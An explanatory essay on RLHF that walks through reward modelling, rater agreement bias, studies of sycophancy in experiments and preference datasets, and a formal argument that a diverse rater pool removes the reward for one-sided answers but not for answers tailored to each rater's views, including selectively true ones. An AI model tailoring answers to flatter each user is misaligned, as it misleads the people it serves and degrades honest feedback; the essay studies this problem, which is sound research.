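# Why a diverse pool of raters does not stop a model that agrees with each of them

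## How human ratings train a model, and why a diverse pool looks like protection

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a joke is in good taste. A well-known side effect is sycophancy, the trained model's tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong. One likely cause is that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. A diverse pool of raters therefore looks like protection, because raters who disagree seem likely to cancel each other out, but they do so only under conditions that RLHF does not always meet.

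### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a model whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs in their town. The model writes two answers. The first focuses on studies that found few job losses, the second on small employers who might cut hours. A rater (a person whose judgements developers use to train or score a model) picks one. The rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user who votes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rating scales with five or eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, though developers often reduce the result to a win or loss before training.

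Many thousands of such choices make up the preference data. Developers use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer as input and puts out a single number, the answer's score. What connects scores to choices is usually the Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

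This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%, so each further point adds less than the one before. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would leave every predicted choice unchanged, and a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

Fitting the reward model applies the rule in reverse, working from choices to scores. For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model put the preferred answer two points ahead, and about 2.13 if it put that answer two points behind. Training adjusts the scores to reduce these penalties. When 73 of 100 raters pick the first minimum-wage answer, the best-fitting lead is close to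 one point. When the raters split evenly, the best-fitting lead is zero, which is the main reason people hope a diverse pool will offer protection.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal in its standard form as

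$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the model before this stage. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second penalizes drift from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so training pushes the model harder toward high scores. Raters need not take part in this stage, because the reward model scores answers in their place. The language model therefore learns to satisfy whatever patterns the reward model picked up from the raters' choices, good or bad.

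RLHF is now only one part of this kind of training. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. AI systems now supply some of the preference judgements, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train on these judgements without building a separate reward model. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that almost everything said about the raters' role in RLHF also applies to those methods, because they too learn from people's preferences.

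Standard practice, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), is to fit one reward model to everybody's pooled judgements. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) likewise says that most methods treat the feedback as if one person had given it all. It is hard to treat raters separately because few datasets both record who made each choice and have several people judge the same item, partly because of the cost. The rater's identity is therefore usually missing from the data, but the prompt remains, along with anything it reveals about the person who wrote it.

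### Sycophancy, agreement bias and three roles

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which includes flattering a user's poem as well as agreeing with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition that is more useful here. They call a model sycophantic when it endorses a view the user has stated or implied, even though accuracy or sound judgement calls for a different answer. For example, a user who asks why so-called experts keep lying about the climate has implied a view without stating it. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy by giving a model prompts that convey a false view and averaging how strongly its answers endorse that view.

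Their definition of sycophancy excludes errors that come from ignorance. A model is sycophantic if it gives most people the right date for a battle but gives a wrong one to a user who has just mentioned it, whereas a model that gives everyone the wrong date is incompetent.

Agreement bias is a rater's tendency to score an answer higher because it matches the rater's own view, apart from the answer's quality. When a rater holds a true belief and prefers the true answer, the reason may be good judgement, agreement bias or both, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. The bias is visible only when the answer that matches the rater's view isn't the better one, for instance when the rater is mistaken or when two equally good answers lean different ways. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in real preference data, where raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's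 views.

Three roles are easy to confuse: the prompt author, who writes the message the model answers; the rater, who judges the answer; and the later user, who talks to the finished model, usually without ever having rated anything. One person can hold more than one role. In an early Anthropic interface, paid workers talked with the model and chose between two replies, so they were both prompt authors and raters. When a ChatGPT user picks the better of two replies, that user fills all three roles. In other projects, one group collects the prompts and another compares the answers.

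The effect of agreement bias depends on whether the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. The bias favors the rater's view, the wording of the prompt reflects its author's view, and sycophancy means siding with the user's view. If a supporter of a higher minimum wage writes the prompt and an opponent rates the answers, an answer that sides with the author gets no help from the rater's bias and may well be rated lower because of it. If the supporter does both jobs, an answer that sides with the author also sides with the rater. Lambert lists whether the two should be different people for exactly this reason as an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman. Splitting the jobs has a practical drawback, since a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time and cannot easily wait for a stranger to judge each reply.

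### The case for a mixed pool

Developers have differed on whether they want raters to think for themselves. For its 2022 InstructGPT models, OpenAI favoured raters who agreed with its researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Coyne calls this treating raters as an extension of the designers. On that reading, a varied pool has no particular value, because the aim is to reproduce one set of opinions cheaply. The same year, Anthropic mostly did not filter raters by agreement. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checking. On this reading, raters provide evidence, and a developer learns more from many raters of different kinds than from a few similar ones.

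People often notice a harm only if it could affect them or someone they know, so Coyne argues that a pool of raters needs a wide range of members to catch a wide range of harms. Breadth matters more here than proportional representation, because a group can be a tiny share of the population and still be the only one to see what is wrong with an answer.

The other part concerns agreement bias directly. The two answers to the minimum-wage question could be equally accurate and equally well written. If all 100 raters favour a rise, and each leans a little towards the answer that fits their view, the first answer still wins most of the comparisons. The reward model scores it higher, and the language model learns to argue for a rise whoever is asking. If 50 raters favour a rise and 50 oppose it, with equally strong leanings, the votes split evenly and the fitted lead is zero. A slanted answer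 loses as many votes in one camp as it gains in the other, so only qualities that both camps value, such as clarity or accuracy, still affect the score.

That is a strong argument, and it allows for biased raters as long as their biases point in different directions. Real pools can be varied enough for the argument to matter in practice. PRISM, a dataset that *Hidden Consensus* cites, gathered preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

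A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports this intuition. It applies when a group votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the probability of a correct majority then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty as that number grows without limit. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly weighted towards the truth, and over a great many tosses the weighting is almost sure to show.

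Three voters are few enough to work by hand. If each is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. A correct majority therefore has a chance of 64.8%, a modest gain over a single voter. For $n$ voters, with $n$ odd, the same reasoning gives the sum

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

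in which each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right. For 101 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the terms from 51 upwards add up to about 0.98. A crowd of people who are each wrong two times in five reaches the wrong verdict about one time in fifty. Weaker raters need larger numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority passes 80% reliability with 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, with 71 voters at 55%, and with 1,771 at 51%.

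The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If each of the 101 raters were right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a popular misconception had reached most of them, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time. Independence is also harder to get than it looks. Raters who never meet and vote in secret can still make the same mistakes because they have read the same newspapers or learned the same rule of thumb. These influences, which statisticians call common causes, usually push people's errors in the same direction.

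A majority vote improves accuracy less when the voters make the same errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three automatic classifiers that sorted speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single classifier, and at least 70% of each classifier's errors were also made by at least one of the others.

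Adding more raters of the same kind mostly repeats the same errors. Raters with different backgrounds and sources of information are more likely to make different mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more independent the judgements are, the more likely it is that when some voters are wrong, others will be right. So for a developer worried about agreement bias, recruiting raters who disagree and averaging their ratings looks like a sensible remedy.

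A further assumption is that all the jurors vote on the same proposition. Combining a hundred and one verdicts can make the result more reliable only if they concern the same defendant. RLHF data is often closer to single verdicts on many different defendants, because different raters judge different answers to different prompts and the reward model pools their judgments afterwards.

The raters have different views, but they all prefer answers that match their own. A model that can infer each rater's views may therefore give each of them a different answer.

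## How strongly people prefer answers that agree with them

Long before anyone trained a chatbot, psychologists were studying whether people with opposed views share a preference for evidence that agrees with them. They usually show people two versions of the same evidence that differ only in which side they favour. More recent experiments use a similar method with AI answers. Researchers have also looked for this preference in the data used to train reward models, where it is smaller and less consistent than the experiments suggest.

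### One piece of evidence, two conclusions

In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people with strong views for or against capital punishment to judge the methods of studies on whether it deters murder, which the researchers had invented. Two versions had identical methods, but the death penalty lowered the homicide rate in one and raised it in the other. On average, both supporters and opponents thought the research was better done when its result agreed with their view. In 2003 Cohen ran a similar test with a welfare policy, telling some participants that most Democrats in Congress strongly backed it and others that most Republicans did. Supporters of each party liked the policy more when they believed their own party backed it.

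*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments of this kind, with over 18,000 participants, all in the United States. The two versions had to match closely, which ruled out studies where people read differently argued essays for each side. Participants also had to judge the information itself, such as the quality of a study's method. This was required because changing a general opinion after reading evidence may be sensible, while thinking worse of a method only because of its result is harder to justify.

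The average correlation between whether the information suited people and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, which converts to a difference of about half a standard deviation. At that size, someone who saw the welcome version would give a higher rating than someone who saw the unwelcome version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a lead of a little under 0.6 points. This is only a rough guide to the size of the bias in RLHF, where raters usually see two answers side by side. A real difference in quality would often outweigh a bias of this size, but a reward model fitted to many thousands of choices would almost certainly learn it.

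The figure was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, with no reliable difference between them. Both groups had the same kind of bias, but it favored opposite political views. When Ditto and colleagues polled 951 visitors to a research website, Democrats thought the average Republican was more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse.

In the earlier example, 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a higher minimum wage balanced each other only because the two groups were equally biased toward answers that agreed with them. If one group's bias were twice as strong as the other's, an evenly split pool would still tilt the reward model toward the more biased group's view.

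Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed that liberals and conservatives are equally biased in *False Equivalence* (2019). They argued that most of the experiments weren't designed to compare the two groups. Researchers who want to show that bias exists choose topics and materials likely to provoke everybody, which can hide a difference between liberals and conservatives. Their argument has some support, since only 11 of the 48 articles that met the criteria gave enough information to calculate separate effects for the two groups. Ditto and colleagues had to ask the other researchers for further analyses or data. They replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the experiments covered issues central to American politics, and that a fair comparison requires both sides to have a similar motive and opportunity to be biased.

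Both points can be true. The meta-analysis is good evidence that the two camps are about equally biased when a topic provokes them about equally. It is weaker evidence about a pool of raters, because the topics they see depend on what people ask. The dispute is about which camp is more biased and what to call the effect, and neither side of the dispute found a camp that judges welcome and unwelcome information alike.

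### Why agreement can look like quality

Baron and Jost also objected to the word "bias" because, in their view, the participants were drawing a reasonable inference. Someone with good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite, just as a chemist would doubt an experiment in which mass disappeared.

Psychologists usually explain this preference as motivated reasoning. People want some conclusions to be true, so they apply softer standards to evidence for them and look harder for flaws in evidence against them.

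The rival explanation needs no such wish. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro worked it out for newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers usually can't check a report themselves, so they judge a paper's quality partly by whether its reports sound right, and a report sounds right when it fits what they already believe. A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a source is either competent, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right 50% of the time. A reader thinks the two equally likely, and is 80% sure that a higher minimum wage costs few jobs. A competent source will agree with this reader with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a useless one with probability 0.5. If the source does agree, Bayes' rule gives

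$$P(\text{competent} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.74}{0.74 + 0.50} \approx 0.60$$

If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 0.34. A reader who is 80% sure of the opposite will draw the opposite conclusion from the same report, with the same strength. A reader with no opinion learns nothing about the source either way, and all three have reasoned soundly from their initial beliefs.

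Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that newspapers that want a reputation for quality have an incentive to slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The incentive weakens when readers also get independent evidence of what happened. A language model in training is in a similar position, except that it can slant its answers differently for each reader.

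Experiments have trouble separating wishful thinking from honest inference from prior beliefs. Ditto and colleagues concede that nobody can completely rule out such inference, although they chose the designs least open to that explanation. The distinction makes little difference to the preference data, because either way raters with opposite views each score an answer higher because it matches their own. It matters more for remedies, since good evidence can correct an honest inference but may do little against wishful thinking.

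People can accept correction. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, checked the headlines with a chatbot set up to lean left or right, and rated them again. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the participant's. The chatbot's perceived politics made a difference only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. Less encouragingly, participants also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong. But someone can accept a correction and still dislike receiving it, and RLHF records how much raters like an answer.

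### How people rate AI answers that take their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly people prefer answers that agree with them in two experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 participants each read a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had found the writer at fault in every dispute used. Participants then read an AI answer that sided with either the writer or the forum, and answered questions from the writer's point of view. In the other experiment, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either did or did not tend to affirm what they had done. In both, participants rated the quality of the agreeing answers 9% higher, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale.

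Only the live experiment tests agreement with the rater's own view. In the other experiment, people responded as if they held a stranger's view, and the effect was about as large. This matters because paid annotators often have to imagine themselves as the user.

In the live experiment, agreement also made people surer of their own view before they rated the answers. Those who had talked with the affirming chatbot considered themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked with the other one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

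Each of these participants saw only one kind of answer, whereas a rater in RLHF compares answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 Americans to describe a personal matter they wanted advice on and discuss it briefly with each of three unlabelled versions of the same model. One version affirmed the participant's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, and all three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. The order of the versions made no detectable difference.

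That is a clear majority, but 45.4% chose something else, so raters tend to prefer answers that match their views, but some do not. People who chose the affirming version were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

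These reasons don't fit Gentzkow and Shapiro's account well, since people who took agreement as a sign of competence should have thought the advice was better. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the affirming version scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, with no reliable difference in how informative it seemed. But we would expect people to want understanding most when they ask about personal dilemmas. When they ask about wages or vaccines, their preference for agreement may depend more on taking it as a sign of competence. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the agreeing model more even on personal conflicts, so both explanations probably contribute.

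In the best comparison for political opinions, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned 200 people to one of four versions of a model and had them discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The baseline version had no special instructions. One version was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, another to be strongly sycophantic, and the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, while remaining respectful. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust.

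The two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline, probably because the baseline was already very agreeable. On three tests where an even-handed model would match the user's stated view half the time, the baseline matched it 72% to 80% of the time. Participants seem to have rated the model lower for contradicting them, but not much higher for extra flattery. With only about fifty people per version, a modest increase could have gone undetected. If the pattern holds, the comparisons to watch in preference data are those between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them.

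Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed the model's manner as well as how readily it agreed, so participants may have been reacting to a colder tone.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied chatbots' tone and agreement separately. They chose the topic of self-driving cars because opinion was nearly balanced in a trial survey, with 45% of people positive and 40% negative. Each of 224 participants then talked with one of four chatbots. Two presented both advantages and drawbacks throughout. The other two asked for the participant's opinion, then gave supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. Within each pair, one chatbot paid compliments and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

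Adapting made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. On a seven-point scale of perceived authenticity, the complimentary chatbot scored 3.55 when it adapted and 4.03 when it stayed balanced, while the neutral chatbot scored 4.09 and 3.71. Further analysis linked these differences in authenticity to differences in trust. Overall, the adaptive chatbots provoked less irritation and fault-finding.

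The interaction between tone and agreement was small, and it comes from a single experiment on a single topic. The design is still unusually relevant because the adaptive chatbots tailored their answers to people who were almost evenly divided. Agreement lowered trust when it came with praise, probably because the combination made people suspicious. A model that changes the substance of its answer but keeps an even tone may avoid that loss of trust and gain trust from both sides.

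### What raters chose in real preference data

In all these experiments the researchers decided how agreeable each answer would be. Preference data is messier, because the answers also differ in length, accuracy, style and much else. Sharma and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted the model

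$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry rule. The value $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are level. The weight $\alpha_i$ is then what the feature is worth, in points of score, when the other features are equal.

The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though its exact rank depended on the details of the analysis. A rise from 50% to 56% amounts to a lead of about a quarter of a point, well below what the psychology experiments suggested. Raters also favored truthful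 answers.

One limitation is that this regression counts agreement with a correct belief and agreement with a mistake alike.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They analysed three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. For Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries compared answers. An AI grader picked out the claims in each user's message, judged whether they were valid, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

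| Dataset | Who wrote the message | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The rater | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | The rater | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Partly the rater, partly the researchers | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena, and the agreeing answer was usually the right one to prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured inappropriate agreement alone, meaning answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. On that measure, the gaps shrank to +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the data does not support the simple explanation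 that annotators generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter.

The small gaps need careful interpretation because the two answers did not differ on this measure in 80% to 87% of comparisons. Where exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, that answer won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, about 55% in Chatbot Arena and about 50% in Community Alignment. The bias towards inappropriate agreement therefore looks slight in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena partly because raters had few chances to show it.

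These percentages are also not adjusted for other differences between the answers. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models. If the better model is also more willing to correct people, its other strengths will hide some of the voters' preference for agreement. If the better model is the more agreeable one, that preference can look stronger than it is. The grader is another source of error. Two alternative AI graders found gaps in the same direction for all three datasets, but any two graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether they were tied. Random grading mistakes would tend to make a real gap look smaller.

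One large exception to the averages was invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was +23.4 points, compared with +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Reddit disputes also concern such matters, and in them people who have behaved badly hope to hear that they haven't. The gap also tended to be wider when users sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled. For valid claims in such messages, it reached +21.8 points in Chatbot Arena and +19.3 in HH-RLHF.

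Even the harmless part of this preference may lead a reward model to learn that agreement is good in general. If most of the claims in a dataset are true, raters with good judgement will mostly choose agreeing answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. How much later training would amplify the effect is a separate question.

### Whose view the answer matched

The experiments of Ditto, Ibrahim, Naveed and Fain, and Sun and Wang all concern agreement with the participant's own view, as does the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The two studies of preference data instead measure agreement with whatever the prompt author wrote, which is a fair stand-in for the rater's view only if the rater wrote the prompt.

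The raters in HH-RLHF were paid workers who judged replies to their own messages in an early Anthropic interface. Writing the messages was part of the job, so the workers may have feigned some of the opinions in them. The pool was also far from diverse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main group of workers was based in the United States, and that at one stage roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. Chatbot Arena's voters also write their own questions, but they have no employer to please.

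Community Alignment differs in who wrote the opening message. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* explains that some conversations opened with a message from the researchers and others with one from the rater, who then wrote all the later messages. When the researchers wrote the opening message, any view in it was theirs. In a mixed pool, raters who shared that view and raters who rejected it would offset each other, so the gap could be near zero however strongly each rater favoured answers that matched their own opinion.

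Sharma and colleagues give some idea of how raters judge replies to somebody else's views. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they showed five crowdworkers without internet access a persuasive answer that endorsed it and a helpful answer that corrected it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

There is only limited evidence that rater diversity explains the near-zero gap in Community Alignment, whose raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools may better capture people's dislike of unwarranted validation, but the gap stayed close to zero, at +0.7 points, when they kept only the English-language data. Among American raters alone, the gap for valid factual claims was +3.4 points, far below the +14.5 in HH-RLHF, whose workers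 were also mainly American, so national diversity can't explain that difference. Diversity within one country might explain some of it, because the American raters in Community Alignment were still a much broader group than twenty prolific crowdworkers.

The near-zero average among American raters also hides sizeable leanings in opposite directions. These raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points for false factual claims, but the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points for contested claims that users made about themselves. Both figures are based on a few hundred comparisons.

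Annotators in Community Alignment were also trained, picked one answer out of four and often explained their choice in writing, all of which may have encouraged them to think about the answer's merits. The subject matter was more personal too, with 37% of the analysed conversations involving the user's view of themselves, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. A better check would compare the conversations that annotators opened with those that the researchers opened. If the gap were near zero even when raters had stated their own views, the bias would really be weak in this pool. If the gap appeared only in those conversations, the overall figure would mostly reflect the mix of opening messages.

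The set of answers offered also affects the result. For the opening turn of each conversation, the researchers had a model write three answers together, with the instruction that they should represent diverse values, and added one ordinary answer. A religious traditionalist and a secular liberal could therefore each pick the answer that agreed with their own views. But the AI grader scored only whether an answer endorsed the claims in the message, so it could easily have given both answers the same score.

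Most datasets don't offer even that much choice. The Community Alignment paper tested whether training could steer a model towards particular values, such as traditional or secular ones, using an AI judge in place of raters who held those values. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, fine-tuning barely worked, because nearly all the candidates favoured similar values. When the answers were deliberately varied, the trained models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The data can show a rater's preference for their own view only if one of the candidate answers matches it, and a model that tailors its answers supplies a match for every rater whose view it can guess.

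## Why the bias cancels for a single answer and returns with tailored ones

Averaging ratings removes errors that push different raters in different directions and keeps errors that push them all the same way. Agreement bias can cancel out when every rater sees the same answer, but it remains when each rater sees an answer tailored to their views. Simple arithmetic shows why, and also when tailoring an answer loses more than it gains.

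### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose a hundred people score the same answer. Some are tired, misread a sentence or click the wrong button. These random errors push scores up about as often as down, so they mostly cancel. If the errors are independent, averaging the 100 scores reduces the typical error to a tenth of what it is for a single score.

Other errors push every score the same way. If all the raters take confident prose as a sign of expertise, they all score confident answers a little too high, and the average of a million scores is as inflated as a single one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that sustained stress during annotation could have a similar effect by changing what people reward.

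Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out how much averaging can do between these extremes. In this model, a judge's score combines true quality, a lasting bias and fresh random noise. Any bias that all judges share passes straight through the average. The part that varies between judges shrinks, but only as far as the judges really differ. If that part has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges on a panel of $k$ have correlation $\rho$, its variance in the panel's average is

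$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

With no correlation, this falls towards zero as the panel grows. With correlation $\rho$, it can't fall below $\rho\sigma^2$. Averaging twelve judges trained so alike that $\rho$ is 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, but it cuts random noise to 29% of one judge's.

A bias of this sort is a bonus that a judge gives to answers with a certain feature. If the feature is "argues for a higher minimum wage", supporters' bonuses and opponents' penalties cancel in an evenly split pool, as before. If the feature is "matches the reader's view", the same raters with the same preferences all give it a bonus, so the average keeps it. A single answer can argue for a higher minimum wage whoever reads it, but only a set of tailored answers can match the view of every reader in a divided pool.

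A language model that compares two answers may have a similar pair of biases, favouring whichever answer comes first and favouring the longer one. Developers can show it each pair in both orders and average the results. The bonus for coming first then cancels because each answer gets it once, but the longer answer keeps its advantage because it is longer in both orders. Arbuzov lists this as a case where opposite biases cancel and a shared one remains. Averaging would not cancel the bonus for coming first if the same answer came first every time. Tailoring has a very similar effect, because answers that agree with each rater get the bonus for agreement every time.

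### When tailoring pays

Let a rater's score for an answer be

$$s = q + b\,a$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality as raters see it, $b$ is the weight they put on agreement, and $a$ is +1 if the answer endorses the rater's view, 0 if it takes no side, and −1 if it opposes the rater's view. For now, we assume that all raters see the same quality and have the same positive $b$.

Suppose a share $p$ of the pool holds one view and everyone else holds the opposite view. A single answer that endorses the first view gets $q+b$ from its supporters and $q-b$ from its opponents, so its average is

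$$p(q+b) + (1-p)(q-b) = q + b(2p-1)$$

Tailored answers of the same quality get $q+b$ from everyone, whatever $p$ is. Compared with flattering only the majority, tailoring moves each minority rater from $-b$ to $+b$ and leaves the majority as it was. The average gain is

$$2b \cdot \min(p,\,1-p)$$

This is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, $b$, when the pool is evenly split. Diversity removes the reward for flattering one side, but not the reward for flattering each rater separately.

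Flattery usually lowers quality somewhat, because a one-sided answer leaves things out. In the following example, the pool is evenly split, $b$ is 0.2, and taking a side lowers quality from 0.7 to 0.6.

| Answer | Quality | Score from supporters | Score from opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Favours a higher minimum wage for every reader | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
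| Tailored to each reader | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The balanced answer beats the one-sided answer, as proponents of a diverse pool would expect. But it loses to the tailored answers, even though they are no better in quality than the one-sided answer.

If $c$ is the quality lost by taking a side, tailoring beats balance when $b > c$, whatever the make-up of the pool. The make-up does matter for one-sided flattery, which beats balance only when $b(2p-1) > c$. With the numbers above, more than 75% of the pool would have to share a view before flattering that view beat balance, so diversity does protect against a model that takes the same side with everyone.

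The condition is easier to meet when the rater is mistaken. A truthful answer then contradicts the rater and scores $q-b$, while an agreeing answer scores $q-c+b$, so the agreeing answer wins when $2b > c$. If $b$ is 0.2, a truthful answer of quality 0.7 scores 0.5, while a false answer that agrees with the rater scores 0.55 even if its apparent quality is only 0.35. In the psychology experiments, welcome information led by a little under 0.6 points. That lead corresponds to $2b$, which would put $b$ near 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The preference data suggested a smaller figure.

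The quantity $c$ measures only the loss of quality that raters notice. People who hold a misconception often can't see what is wrong with an answer that repeats it. For them $c$ may be close to zero, in which case even a slight agreement bias is enough to favor that answer.

A tailored answer also need not contain anything false. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask about the evidence on intermittent fasting. One hopes it works and hears about benefits for weight. The other suspects a fad and hears that it has no clear advantage over ordinary calorie restriction. A careful rater could check every sentence in either reply and find nothing to mark down.

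*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) shows that selective truth can win a challenger an election they would otherwise lose. In the model, the challenger's policy lies somewhere between −1 and 1, and only the challenger knows where. The current policy is at 0. One group of voters would most like −0.2, another would most like 0.4, and the challenger needs both. No public message can win over both groups, because whatever attracts one puts off the other, but private messages can. If the policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, the challenger tells the left-leaning group so, and tells the right-leaning group that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range is just attractive enough to the group that hears it. If all policies are equally likely, private messages raise the challenger's chance of winning from zero to 30%.

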